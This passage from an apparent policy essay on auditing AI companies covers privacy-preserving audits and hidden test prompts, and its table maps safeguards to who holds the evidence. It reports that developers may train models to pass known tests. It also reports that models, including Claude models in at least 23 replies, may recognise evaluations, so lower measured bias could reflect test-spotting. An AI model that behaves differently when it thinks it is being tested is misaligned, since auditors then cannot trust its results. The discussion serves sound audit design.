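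Privacy is a stronger objection, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Auditors could bring their own classification rules, run them inside the company's systems, and take away only totals and error rates. Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share. Auditors will still need to read some conversations to check the totals, and the company could ask users for permission to include theirs.

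Companies can also train a model to pass a known test. Guo and Wolfe published OpenAI's own adherence tests, which helps openness but makes high scores on them less informative over time. Auditors should therefore keep some prompts private, write new ones for each audit and choose their own measures. They should also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, and withdraw their conclusions when that model changes. Liang and colleagues' method helps with this because the developer must commit to a model before the auditor picks the test.

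A model may also recognize a test without any help from its developer. Finke and Casper found at least 23 replies in which Claude models suspected a test or a fabricated story. The newest models from the four companies with a clear bias showed the least bias, which could mean that they are fairer or better at spotting tests. Basing prompts on real users' messages would make tests harder to recognize. Auditors with inside access could measure the same behavior in ordinary conversations.

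### Where the evidence is

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Who holds the evidence | Public today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-benefit charter | Minutes of a board giving up forecast revenue for users' sake, and citing the charter | The board | Charter yes, minutes no |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A dated objection by the trustees and a changed decision | The trustees and Anthropic's board | Trust agreement yes, record of objections no |
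| OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee | Reasons, length and cost of each delay the committee requested | The committee and OpenAI | Only that it formally requested two delays |
| Value specification: the text | Every edition, with a reason for each change | The developer | Editions mostly, reasons in part |
| Value specification: the model | Adherence results for each version, reward weights and rater instructions | Anyone can run the tests; the developer holds the rest | Some test results, few training details |
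| Independent review of well-being claims | Starting rates, error rates and unredacted findings | The developer and its reviewers | Selected figures |
| Legal mandates | Enforcement decisions, and the files companies give regulators | Regulators and courts | Laws yes, most files no |
| Promises about advertising | Revenue forecasts from before the decision, and tests of whether ads change answers | The developer has the forecasts; anyone can run the tests | Policies yes, forecasts no |
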